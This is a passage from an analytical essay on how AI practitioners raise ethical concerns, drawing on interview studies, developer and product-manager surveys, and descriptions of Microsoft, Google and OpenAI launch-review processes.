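Resignation had mixed results. One contractor who walked away was replaced, and came to think he should have taken the contract and done it badly. The engineer building the debt model was the project's only serious software developer, and he could not imagine that the others managed to deploy it after he left, though this was a guess. The engineer with the geofence idea also resigned, and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. He explained that a resignation can make a consulting firm look incapable of managing its work. If that frightened the client into cancelling, his resignation achieved more than his proposal had, but the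 client may have had other reasons.

People's ability to take such risks depended heavily on their private circumstances. One interviewee had received life insurance money after his father died and no longer needed the salary. Others mentioned savings, few debts or parents who would take them in. Taking risks was harder for people with children, medical conditions or an H-1B, a US work visa tied to a job. An H-1B holder who loses that job has to find another quickly or leave the country, and one interviewee said people in this position take whatever is available.

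A man who questioned how a job-matching service in the aid sector vetted employers had a contract that prevented his director from firing him, but the director told him that the sector was small and his career in it was more or less over. Ethical concerns could also affect practitioners' health. The insurance engineer, who left more than one job over such concerns, was once so distressed that he threw up in the parking lot before work.

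The earlier model of speaking up used a single number for the harm a person would suffer from retaliation. Based on these accounts, that harm seems to differ greatly between colleagues who see the same fault. Testers on work visas may have more to lose, so a company where most testers hold them may receive fewer objections than a rival with an equally faulty product.

### Ethics staff who can only advise

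Responsible-AI staff are in a different position, because raising concerns is their job. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. It describes decoupling, a lasting gap between a company's stated principles and its daily practice. The staff seldom met open hostility, and most product teams said they wanted to help, but the staff lacked the authority to require a change. A former ethics worker at a large company said that sometimes no vice president would support the team if it got in the way of somebody's launch.

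Product teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model and shortly before deploying it, when acting on a serious recommendation meant rushing or missing a deadline. Staff who joined at the design stage had better experiences, and one of them asked why teams came to ethics review so late. Part of the reason is probably that product managers control the schedule and the company judges them by launches and metrics.

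Metrics also raised the standard of proof. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that the platform caused harm in real life, with evidence strong enough to convince managers that they would lose more money by leaving the platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Like the Challenger engineers, he had to prove harm before anyone would hold back, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to finding it. Other staff had no clear standard to apply. When they gave engineers a tool for measuring fairness, the engineers asked whether they needed a score of 80% or 85%, and often there was no agreed answer, so no product could fail the test.

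Ethics staff had little formal power, so they relied on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations broke up. One intern's team had three bosses in three months. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to find a problem just before or after a launch. He would then "basically need to be the whistleblower," and he saw no protection for whistleblowers. Many interviewees thought the pressure fell hardest on people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

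A small minority described a firmer process, in which their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development and then a committee's approval for any product classed as a sensitive use. These interviewees usually liked the arrangement.

*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) draws on 75 interviews with technologists between 2021 and 2023. When Widder asked which tasks felt like a chore, interviewees most often named the paperwork for releasing a system, including ethics questionnaires. One machine-learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out the release steps for one product, and her colleagues left them to her from then on. People who fill in forms reluctantly are unlikely to volunteer a doubt that the forms don't cover. Widder also found that concerns expressed in numbers gained legitimacy more easily than concerns based on someone's own experience,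 which puts a tester who merely finds a chatbot unsettling at a disadvantage.

### Turning an ethical concern into a business one

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight US technology companies between February and July 2023. These staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. One team got a fairness metric into its company's A/B testing system, but a member said that "having people take action on it is another" matter. Fixing a problem can force a product team to drop a feature or miss a deadline, whereas measuring it seldom interferes with the team's work.

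Ethics staff sometimes struggled even to test products. One participant described product teams that gave them no access to the version users would get, so they had to write scripts to collect its outputs from outside. An applied scientist brought in three months before a major launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures.

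The staff who did win changes usually relied on legal compliance, product quality or a crisis. Legal compliance worked best. One participant said that a single lawyer calling something a regulatory requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. Ali and colleagues quote an ethics worker who very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams that she was there to help them make a better product. During elections, public unrest or a wave of bad press, ethics staff got unusual freedom to change products, and one engineer's emergency work on sensitive content later grew into a broader project.

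Many outcomes were compromises. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it considered the ability to handle them an exciting selling point, but it accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

Some harms are hard to address through business arguments. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a problem fixed if it posed no legal risk in the near or medium term and fixing it would hurt the product's results. Work on harms to small groups was also hard to justify, because those harms barely affected the main metrics. One participant's team had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the company moved that work to legal compliance. The participant felt that it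 now served the company rather than the people using its products. Protecting the company sometimes created a new harm. For example, blocking every output that contains certain words for identity groups reduces the risk of an offensive answer, but it also removes those groups from the product.

The product-quality argument also depends on the fault annoying users. In the invented companion mode, clinginess brings users back, so it looks like an improvement in the product team's own figures. OpenAI had this problem with the April 2025 update, which users in its A/B tests liked. A tester who objects to clinginess would have to find a law against it or wait for a crisis, by which time people have already been hurt. A business reason can also stop applying. If the facial-recognition team hires more engineers, it loses its stated reason against identification, although the concerns about surveillance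 are unchanged.

Several of the staff interviewed saw their role as providing information and thought that product managers should make the final decision. One was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought the product manager should weigh responsible-AI results against cost and benefits to users. An ethics team with a veto but no responsibility for the product might block too much. But leaving the decision to product managers is harder to defend when their own performance reviews depend on the launch.

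Designers use a quieter version of the same method. Richmond Wong's *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work* (2021) draws on interviews with designers and user researchers at large US technology companies and observations at professional meetups. Their tactics aimed to make room for their own expertise on social values, make those values visible and relevant to colleagues, and change how the organisation works. Wong calls the resistance "soft" because it often relies on the industry's own way of thinking. Ahlawat and colleagues, summarising earlier research on designers, give the example of presenting usability for neglected groups as an untapped market.

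One of the people Widder and colleagues interviewed tried something similar. She pointed out that a famous virtual-reality program allowed for different skin colours and for users with one hand, and suggested that her company's product could do the same. She was told that nobody had asked for it. This tactic may still change colleagues' habits over several years, but such a slow effect is very hard to connect to any particular deployment decision. In the later *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Wong (2025) argues for building lasting support for ethics work across the organisation instead of producing more tools. The geofence case supports him, because that engineer had already found both the problem and a solution.

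### What has changed since 2023

Companies have become more formal about this work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Studies from before 2023 mostly describe individual advocates who improvised. Later ones more often report specialised jobs, compulsory checklists, internal audits and oversight committees. In one of these studies, a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, when they thought that people in general took AI ethics more seriously than before. The minority with formal reviews in Ali and colleagues' study may therefore be larger today.

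Priorities seem to have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often rank responsible-AI work below other AI development. This total counts papers rather than companies, and it covers the whole period, so it cannot show whether the problem has eased. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports that practitioners felt exhausted and discouraged when colleagues repeatedly dismissed their fairness concerns as impractical. If such people give up or leave, a company could have fewer staff willing to use its ethics procedures forcefully, even if it has added more procedures.

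Practitioners in China also describe testing that starts late. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people there involved in red teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its faults before others do. Eleven described testing that began only after the software was built, and four said that it sometimes came just before release. More than half the participants had under a year's experience of this work, and some were university researchers. Several described pressure from superiors to hold back, which the American studies barely mention. On the fifth day of one test, a boss hinted that the red team should let the defending team win, to avoid trouble later. Another team found that it could pause the sensors feeding a weather-prediction system, and angry leaders ordered it to stop the attacks. When managers weaken a test, practitioners have less evidence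 to escalate, and the product may pass review without anyone misreporting the results.

Standards set outside the company had more influence. A tester on a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up said that early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, which put the team under a lot of pressure. The product director, who could argue with the red team, had no power to waive Apple's rules. Companies can also aim to only just meet outside rules. An engineer at an e-commerce platform said that his company would aim to be "the second least" compliant on AI safety, since regulators were unlikely to single it out.

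*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) found that employees outside the governance team largely ignored or dismissed responsible-AI concerns, even at a company that had put substantial effort into AI governance. The researchers observed projects there as well as interviewing staff. When asked about possible concerns after several project meetings, a data scientist immediately said there were none. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the company made them compulsory. These employees saw nothing to object to, and managers had not silenced them. The study covers only one company, and staff who expect no response may stop looking for problems, but it gives reason not to assume that most AI teams are full of worried engineers whom executives overrule.

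### Volunteers, memory and missing managers

The earlier studies' findings may reflect whom they recruited. Widder and colleagues looked for people who had had an ethical concern, and they say their results cannot show how common any concern is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The direction of any resulting bias is unclear, since such agreements can hide products that staff stopped as well as products they failed to stop.

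Interviewees may also misremember what they thought and did. An engineer who knows how a project ended may recall being more certain beforehand than he was. Because people like to present themselves well, someone who did a half-hearted job on a spam system might later remember it as sabotage. Widder and colleagues acknowledge both risks. A study that recorded concerns before launch and then followed the products would avoid much of this, but a company would have to let researchers observe its work.

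Few managers appear in these interviews. The one who rejected the geofence might say that he had two engineers and a deadline, and the hospital manager might say that the rushed update fixed something dangerous. Ali and colleagues interviewed one director at a large technology company who had no responsible-AI role. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. The sample is tiny and drawn from acquaintances, but it suggests that some managers ignore ethics staff because they don't know such staff exist. Smith, Luka and colleagues have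 since interviewed product managers directly.

Many of the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed could talk at length about how they found and measured a problem, but admitted they had little insight into how the product team then made its decision. Someone who recommends a change and later sees it in the product may therefore overestimate their influence, if the team was acting on a lawyer's advice, or underestimate it, if nobody told them how much their recommendation mattered.

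## What surveys of product managers and developers show

Interviews show what can happen after an employee objects, but they mostly reach people with a story to tell. Surveys also reach people who never had a concern, so they give a better idea of how common doubts, safeguards and refusals are. But survey answers are self-reported, and none of the surveys of product managers and developers tracked whether an objection changed a product's release.

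### Guardrails or gatekeepers

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, the 2026 Google-funded study of product managers and generative AI, combines 25 interviews with a survey of 303 people. According to an earlier version, *Responsible Generative AI Use by Product Managers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025), a large technology company based in California invited its own staff and partners to be interviewed. All 25 interviewees worked in the United States, 80% worked in the technology industry, and more than half held senior or director posts.

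The earlier version of the work said that product managers often serve as gatekeepers, and *The playbook for responsible generative AI development and use* (Smith, 2025) used the same word when summarising it. The 2026 version reports that product managers see themselves as guardrails who uphold standards rather than gatekeepers who decide.

A product manager who thinks of herself as a guardrail might check that a chatbot's companion mode doesn't leak private conversations, but not think it her place to delay the launch because the bot is clingy. A tester who thinks the product manager is the gatekeeper would tell her that the bot is clingy and assume the objection had reached the person who decides, so each could believe the other had dealt with it.

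The product managers may have more power than they think, because they usually control the schedule. It is also comfortable to believe that a hard decision is someone else's. One interviewee, Peter (all names are pseudonyms), said that so many teams had to approve a product that he trusted his colleagues to have checked it, and added, "That may be a cop-out." Another, Danny, looked up his company's responsible-AI principles on Google during the interview.

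Smith and colleagues asked every interviewee what their team did to use generative AI responsibly. Nearly all the answers were what the researchers call "micro-moments", small, low-risk actions that need no approval from above. Product managers checked whether the web links in a model's answer existed, or kept customers' data out of another company's model. Virtually nobody described delaying a product. One product manager described a firmer measure, a tool that recorded the source and licence terms of all the data a product used and issued an approval number that security or compliance reviewers could look up later.

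The researchers suggest that product managers may rarely have occasion to take a bold stand, or may not feel able to. The wording of the question may also have played a part, since "using" AI responsibly suggests daily habits more than cancelled launches. People whose employer had forwarded the invitation might also have been reluctant to discuss a product the company had stopped. Still, the interviewees could have mentioned a delay, and doing so would have made them look responsible. Their silence is modest evidence that product managers seldom delay a release on these grounds.

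Practitioners' incentives also favor shipping. One interviewee, Jae, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", so stopping a launch without telling people how to proceed leaves them stuck. Another, Arjun, thought that when leaders make clear that they expect care, everyone else is free "to say the thing they're worried about."

### What 303 people ticked

The survey respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and received $4 for about 15 minutes. Only 49% were product managers. Another 24% worked in product marketing, and the rest included designers and engineers. About a fifth worked in information technology, and the next largest industries were manufacturing and retail. Many respondents probably used chatbots at work but were not involved in releasing one.

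The respondents could tick as many challenges as they liked:

| Challenge in using generative AI responsibly | Share ticking it |
| --- | --- |
| Unclear what responsibility looks like | 76.6% |
| Lack of resources or tools | 46.2% |
| Lack of training | 39.3% |
| Lack of incentives | 37.0% |
| Unclear expectations or relevance to their role | 17.2% |
| None | 27.4% |

The first and last rows add up to more than 100%, so at least 12 people said both that they had no challenges and that they didn't know what responsibility looked like. A dozen careless answers are too few to overturn the 77% figure, but they are a sign that people fill in paid surveys quickly.

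Far more respondents were unsure what responsibility looks like than were unsure what was expected of them. A tester can know that her job is to report harmful behaviour and still not know whether a clingy chatbot counts. Reminding her that safety is everybody's job won't help her much in deciding.

The respondents also rated several obstacles from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Business pressure averaged 3.65, discomfort about raising issues 2.92, and concern about being seen as a troublemaker 2.59, which is below the midpoint of the scale. For most of these people, deadlines and targets seem to matter more than fear of retaliation, although the averages don't rule out a minority who are afraid. Respondents who worried more about being seen as troublemakers also tended to be less comfortable raising issues (a correlation of 0.61).

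Discomfort was somewhat higher among the 17% with unclear expectations, at 3.23 against 2.85 for everyone else. People who cited a lack of incentives also reported more discomfort, as well as more business pressure. Only 19% said they had clear incentives to use generative AI responsibly, and 37% called the lack of incentives a challenge, so more than half of those without clear incentives did not list this as a problem. They may not have expected their employer to reward caution.

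The 2026 paper measures eight self-reported responsible-AI practices. Only 14.2% of respondents, or about 43 people, reported adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a product misbehave. The abstract mentions delaying shipment, but delaying or blocking a release is not among the eight practices, so the survey does not measure how many respondents ever stopped a launch.

### "Fourteen times more likely"

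*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* links having a company policy on responsible AI with testing, with an odds ratio of 14.44. This ratio compares odds, not shares, so it doesn't mean that companies with a policy are fourteen times more likely to test.

The odds of testing are the number of people who test divided by the number who don't. Suppose that 5% test at companies without a policy. Their odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76 at companies with a policy, and 0.76 ÷ 1.76 is about 43%. So 43% test with a policy and 5% without, which is 8.6 times as many. The result depends heavily on the starting share, which is invented in each of these rows:

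| Test without a policy | Test with a policy | Times as many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 13% | 12.7 |
| 5% | 43% | 8.6 |
| 20% | 78% | 3.9 |

The same mistake, treating an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities, occurs where Smith writes that product managers are 2.4 times more likely to adopt safeguards such as assessing for bias when their companies have AI principles and leadership support. In *Gen AI Survey Report*, a statistical output that appears to come from the same survey, 22.5% of respondents without a commitment from leaders test for bias, compared with 40.8% of those with one. The odds ratio is 2.38, but the share who test is only 1.8 times as high, though the difference of 18 percentage points is still substantial.

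These figures don't show that a policy or a leader's commitment causes testing, so a company that publishes a policy shouldn't expect an eightfold increase in testing. Cautious companies may be more likely both to write policies and to test products, and large companies may have more staff for both. Respondents reported whether their own company had a policy, and people who test AI products are more likely to have read it, so they may be more likely to report one. Danny could easily have answered "no" before he searched for his company's principles. Only about 43 respondents did adversarial testing, so estimates of what is associated with it are rough. Comparing the same companies before and after they adopted a policy would be a much better test of whether policies increase testing.

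### Developers and a feature that restricts freedom

Developers are further from the launch decision than product managers, but they can decline to write the code. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the wider San Francisco Bay Area. The survey covered software in general, not only AI. Most respondents worked for companies with more than 1,000 employees, and about 78% were men.

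Over half of the developers had at some point regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. This suggests that many have worked on something they would now want changed. It does not show that half had taken part in quiet shipping, because regret can begin after launch, when an unforeseen harm becomes visible.

The survey then asked respondents what they would do if they felt pressure at work to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens. 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate.

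Unlike a developer who refuses, one who escalates may keep building while a manager considers the concern, and may finish the feature if the manager rejects it. If half of the 26% who would refuse or escalate would escalate, only 13% would refuse. The other 74% may also include people who would respond differently from one another. Miklian and Hoelscher report that over half the developers in social media would do the work "without significant objection", which suggests that other respondents would object and then do it anyway. Their objections could still change the feature.

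The 74% may also include people who would not think they were doing anything wrong. Many ordinary security features, such as login records, could be used for surveillance. A developer might reasonably build one and ask for limits on who can see the data.

Miklian and Hoelscher also found that 81% of developers thought the personal beliefs of their chief executive or founder influenced their products a great deal or a fair amount. This fits the product managers' view that the important decisions are made above them. At small start-ups, 38% believed their product was currently doing more harm than good, compared with 11% at large companies. People at large companies may be more guarded in their answers, or their products may have been through more checks. Many start-up employees were apparently still working on products they considered harmful, so believing that a product does harm often isn't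 enough to make someone leave.

Miklian and Hoelscher call their results exploratory, because the sample is not random and people may have given answers that made them look good.

### Who takes a concern upwards

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* surveyed 217 software practitioners at more than 100 companies about their experiences rather than their intentions. The researchers rejected anyone who failed an attention check. Of the 181 who answered the question, 68 (38%) said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The survey did not ask whether they did the work.

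Among respondents who had noticed ethical issues in their company's software, only 19% said they rarely or never shared their views with more senior colleagues. Of the 116 who answered a question about results, only 31 (27%) said that sharing their views rarely or never influenced the final product.

This is much more encouraging than the interviews, perhaps partly because the survey defined ethical issues broadly. Respondents most often described privacy issues, followed by accessibility issues, such as applications that nobody had tested with a screen reader. A team can often fix such faults without giving up the product, and Widder and colleagues' interviews suggest that narrow concerns are easier to resolve. Respondents may also have counted small changes, such as a reworded consent notice, as having "influenced the final product", and people tend to overestimate how much their own advice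 mattered.

Respondents who spoke up more often also reported more influence (a correlation of 0.585). Speaking up often may increase influence, or people may stop speaking up to managers who don't listen. The second explanation fits Morrison and Milliken's account of silence.

Commercial priorities seemed to matter too. Most respondents said their company put quality standards first when developing features. Of the 22 who said their company put release deadlines first, 14 thought this interfered with ethical considerations. The numbers are small, but they fit what ethics staff say about being consulted just before a launch.

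Women were more likely than men to share concerns with senior colleagues, and Black and South Asian respondents were more likely than white respondents to say that their views had influenced the product. Gender, race and country overlap so much in this sample that the survey can't separate their effects. Of the 217 respondents, 62 were white men from the Global North (roughly, richer countries) and 61 were Black women from the Global South. The differences may reflect how employers in different countries treat objections, or how people there answer survey questions, so they aren't good evidence that people from marginalised groups make better internal critics.

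### Why refusal rates differ so much

Earlier surveys found far more developers ready to refuse than Miklian and Hoelscher did. In January 2018, over 100,000 people took the annual survey run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The survey included ethics for the first time that year. *The Reasonable Developer*, a talk for programmers by Verbeek-Mast, gives the detailed results. A Swiss developer survey produced similar figures in 2020 and 2021, according to swiss made software's *ethics & technology trends*.

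| Survey | What the work was | Would refuse | "It depends" | Would do it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Overflow, 2018 | Clearly unethical code | 58.5% | 36.6% | 4.8% |
| Swiss developers, 2021 | Morally questionable work | 63% | 32% | Just over 1% |
| Miklian and Hoelscher, 2024 | A feature restricting freedoms | 26%, including those who would escalate | No such answer reported | 74% |

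Developers may have become more compliant between 2018 and 2024, but the table is poor evidence for it, because the questions differ so much.

One difference between the surveys is that only Stack Overflow offered "it depends" as an answer, which 36.6% of respondents chose. If all of them had instead said they would write the code, the share willing to do so would have risen from 4.8% to 41.4%. That is still well short of 74%, so the missing option can't explain the whole difference.

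How the surveys described the work probably explains much of the remaining difference. Someone asked about "clearly unethical" code doesn't have to judge whether it is unethical, and few people like to say they would do something they condemn. Miklian and Hoelscher described a security feature that could be misused and left developers to decide how bad it was. They also mentioned pressure, which may have reminded developers that refusing can have consequences. Real requests are more like this one, since a product manager asks for a chatbot that people come back to and doesn't describe it as unethical.

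Respondents can also be less likely to refuse work that is plainly wrong when a survey describes it concretely. In McNamara and colleagues' study, 40% of professional developers were ready to build cheating software after reading a dilemma that did not label the work unethical.

The surveys also sampled people who face different employers, laws and job markets: employees of large Bay Area companies, Swiss developers, and Stack Overflow users worldwide. Nobody has asked the same people all three questions, so it is unknown how much of the difference in answers comes from wording.

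Stack Overflow (2018) stressed that "only tiny fractions" of developers would write unethical code, while Computer Weekly reported from the same answers that around 40% would consider it in certain circumstances. Both are correct, because the 40% includes developers who answered "it depends" as well as those who answered "yes".

Developers were also unsure what to do about unethical code. In the 2018 survey, 35.7% would report it only inside the company, 13.1% would report it publicly, 4.6% would not report it, and 46.6% said that it depended. In Switzerland in 2021, 53% would raise concerns inside the company and 7% would do so publicly, down from 12% a year earlier. Most people who were ready to speak preferred to start with their employer, so the employer usually gets a chance to act before anybody outside hears.

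Nearly 80% of respondents to Stack Overflow's survey thought that developers have an obligation to consider the ethics of their code. Yet when asked who is most responsible for unethical code, 57.5% named upper management, 22.8% the person who had the idea, and 19.7% the developer who wrote it. These views are consistent, but a developer who mainly blames management has an easy reason to write the code. Seeing herself as a guardrail can similarly give a product manager an easy reason to release it.

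### From answers to actions

People probably refuse less often than they say they would. In Bocchiaro and Zimbardo's laboratory study, the predicted refusal rate was 86%, and 21% of students deciding alone refused.

A rough calculation shows how much the gap between predicted and actual refusals could matter. In a company with 1,000 developers, 380 would have received a request they considered unethical if the rate matched the 38% in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* If 58.5% of them refused, as Stack Overflow's respondents predicted of themselves, there would be about 220 refusers. If actual refusals fell short of predictions by as much as they did in the laboratory, there would be about 54. Neither number is a forecast, because the calculation combines different populations and a student experiment. Still, a manager could probably reassign the work each time if 54 developers refused over several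 years, but with 220 refusers the manager would have to change how the company chose its projects.

The gap between what people say they would do and what they do may be smaller for reporting than for refusing. About 49% of Stack Overflow's respondents said without qualification that they would report unethical code, inside the company or publicly. A similar share of witnesses to wrongdoing in Dungan and colleagues' federal survey said they had reported it, although the two groups are so different that the match could be a coincidence. But reporting a problem usually has milder consequences for the employee than refusing an order, so people may find it easier to follow through.

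A better survey would ask developers about the last time they had a serious concern, what they did, and whether the company then changed, delayed or released the product. Miklian and Hoelscher came close by asking developers whether an employer had ever pressed them to build a feature that might restrict human rights, and how they had responded. But their published percentages for building, refusing and escalating come from a hypothetical question.

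## Company review processes and what they have stopped

Surveys record what people did about a concern, but seldom what happened to the product. Companies' own review bodies track those outcomes. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI publicly describe how these bodies work, but say much less about what they have rejected.

| | Who starts a review | Who can stop a launch | Who can overrule | What the company publishes |
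| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | The product team, by answering a questionnaire | Probably the Office of Responsible AI, with senior executives in hard cases | A council led by the president and the chief technology officer | Numbers and types of cases, some case studies |
| Google | The team that wants to launch | A DeepMind forum for models, other reviewers for applications | Presumably senior management | Model cards and safety reports |
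| OpenAI | Company rules, for every model they cover | The chief executive or a delegate | The board | Test results and reasons for major launches, with redactions |

According to these descriptions, no tester or engineer at any of the three companies can stop a launch alone. But they supply much of the evidence, and some engineers at Google have sat on panels that could refuse a project.

### Microsoft's sensitive-uses review

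According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, a team currently answers a small set of factual questions about its product, and software uses the answers to determine which requirements apply. The product also needs a sensitive-uses review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

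The hypothetical companion mode would probably qualify because of the risk of psychological injury. A new Microsoft policy on "sensitive interactions" also requires techniques to prevent humanlike behaviour and sets boundaries to help users avoid emotional entanglement. A Microsoft tester who found a bot clingy could therefore cite a written rule in a launch meeting, which is easier to defend than a personal impression.

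Reviewers then work with the product team on risks and safeguards. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings for office workers, went through this review because it acts on the user's behalf. The reviewers and Microsoft's red team identified the main risks, including hidden instructions in outside content that could hijack the agent. The product team tested for these risks and added safeguards, such as requiring users to approve any action that sends or changes content unless their original instructions allowed it. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June. The review seems to have changed the product, but Microsoft does not say which safeguards the team had planned anyway.

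Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead a council of corporate vice-presidents that sits above the reviewers. The council holds oversight meetings every quarter, so it can presumably discuss only a few cases in detail.

Microsoft mostly describes the reviewers' work as guidance and oversight, so it is unclear whether they could stop a launch that a senior product executive wanted. Smith said in 2019, however, that the company had refused a Californian police agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. In 2023 Microsoft again said it had declined to build and deploy certain applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. A filing under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that appears to be Microsoft's also commits the company to pausing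 development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

### What a count of reviews leaves out

Microsoft gives the most detailed case counts of the three. From July 2025 to June 2026 it handled more than 450 sensitive-use cases and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or roughly two cases and ten reviews per working day. The sensitive-uses team has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, about a quarter of them in the latest year. Nearly 30% of that year's cases were custom systems for particular customers, and more than 30% involved agents or similar autonomous features.

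These numbers show that Microsoft uses the process heavily, but not how many of the 450 reviews ended in refusal. Even a refusal rate would be hard to interpret. A low one might mean that reviewers approve nearly everything, or that teams have learned not to submit proposals they expect to be rejected. The rate would also leave out ideas that teams dropped after an informal chat with a reviewer.

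Products can also miss the review if a team answers the opening questions incorrectly. Microsoft says it has added quality checks on this step. But to measure the influence of mid-level practitioners, an outsider would need to know what each team first proposed, who objected, and what the company released.

### Google's panels and their reorganisation

In 2021 Google had at least three review panels, according to Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters story based on interviews with AI ethics chiefs. About 20 managers, social scientists and engineers sat on Lemonaid, which reviewed possible deals for Google's cloud business. A second cloud committee, Iced Tea, could re-examine services already on sale. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, made rulings for the whole company.

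Google has since rearranged this work. Wired reported in January 2024 that the company had split up its Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against Google's AI principles. In April 2024 Google moved its responsible-AI researchers into Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to bring them closer to the people building models. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the current process. DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Applications go through Google's launch system and central risk reviews by experts, and some also go to forums for particular kinds of product. A separate council of senior managers and Alphabet directors advises on long-term risks.

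Ethics staff complained to Ali and colleagues that they were consulted late. Reviewers inside DeepMind will probably hear about a model earlier, which would help with this problem, but DeepMind now both builds the model and runs the forum that approves it.

The standard that reviewers apply has changed too. Until February 2025, Google's AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google then dropped the list, and the test is now whether the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. A junior reviewer could reject a banned application by pointing to the list, but a product executive can much more easily dispute a judgement about benefits.

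Google publishes model cards, which summarise a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, although in 2025 it published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks after releasing the model. It also reports that one of its red teams completed over 350 exercises that year, but this figure does not show how often a result delayed a launch.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to the company's most capable models and to major changes in how it offers them. The review has five steps:

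1. Staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities and write a capabilities report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, decides whether the model has reached a danger threshold. It can ask for deeper tests, such as trials with outside experts.
3. If the model has reached the "High" threshold, meaning that it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, staff write a second report on the safeguards and how well they work.
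4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes others.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has chosen, decides whether to release the model.

The group has no sign-off authority. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without the group. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". It also tells the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk.

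OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, is stricter on paper. Under it, if a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards bring the risk down. But it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who makes deployment decisions, so the same executives would judge whether the risk was acceptable.

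Only OpenAI's board can overrule its executives. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the board's Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can delay a release until OpenAI deals with its safety concerns. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether it had ever delayed one, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. Executives may take more care because the committee exists, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

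Most concerns about companion mode would never reach the advisory group, because the framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in 2025 and said it would handle that risk through other policies. Its governance framework includes "harmful manipulation", but the term covers things like influence operations and election interference. A tester worried about lonely users would have to go through ordinary product channels, as the people who doubted the April 2025 GPT-4o update did.

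The framework lets any employee ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material. That is more access than most companies offer. An engineer could use it to find out that executives had released a model against the group's advice, and could then complain to the board, but might find out only after the launch.

### Four decisions from 2020 and 2021

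The Reuters story remains one of the best records of specific refusals. In September 2020 a financial firm wanted Google Cloud's help using AI to decide whom to lend to. Google expected credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, but Lemonaid voted unanimously against the project in October because a system trained on past lending could repeat discrimination against people of colour and other groups. It also told the sales team to skip all creditworthiness deals until research on bias had caught up.

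The committee meant this as a pause, and it is unclear whether the pause still holds. Google's general policy on customers' use of generative AI now permits some decisions of this kind. Since a clarification in December 2024, it has allowed automated decisions in high-risk areas, including finance, housing and employment, if a human supervises them. Google said it had always required supervision.

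Google's company-wide council also blocked new features that read emotions from faces, partly because facial cues mean different things in different cultures. It left in place an older service that sorted photographs by joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. Iced Tea began reviewing that service in 2021, but Google's technical documentation still listed the four expressions in 2025. Since February 2025, European law has banned most AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools.

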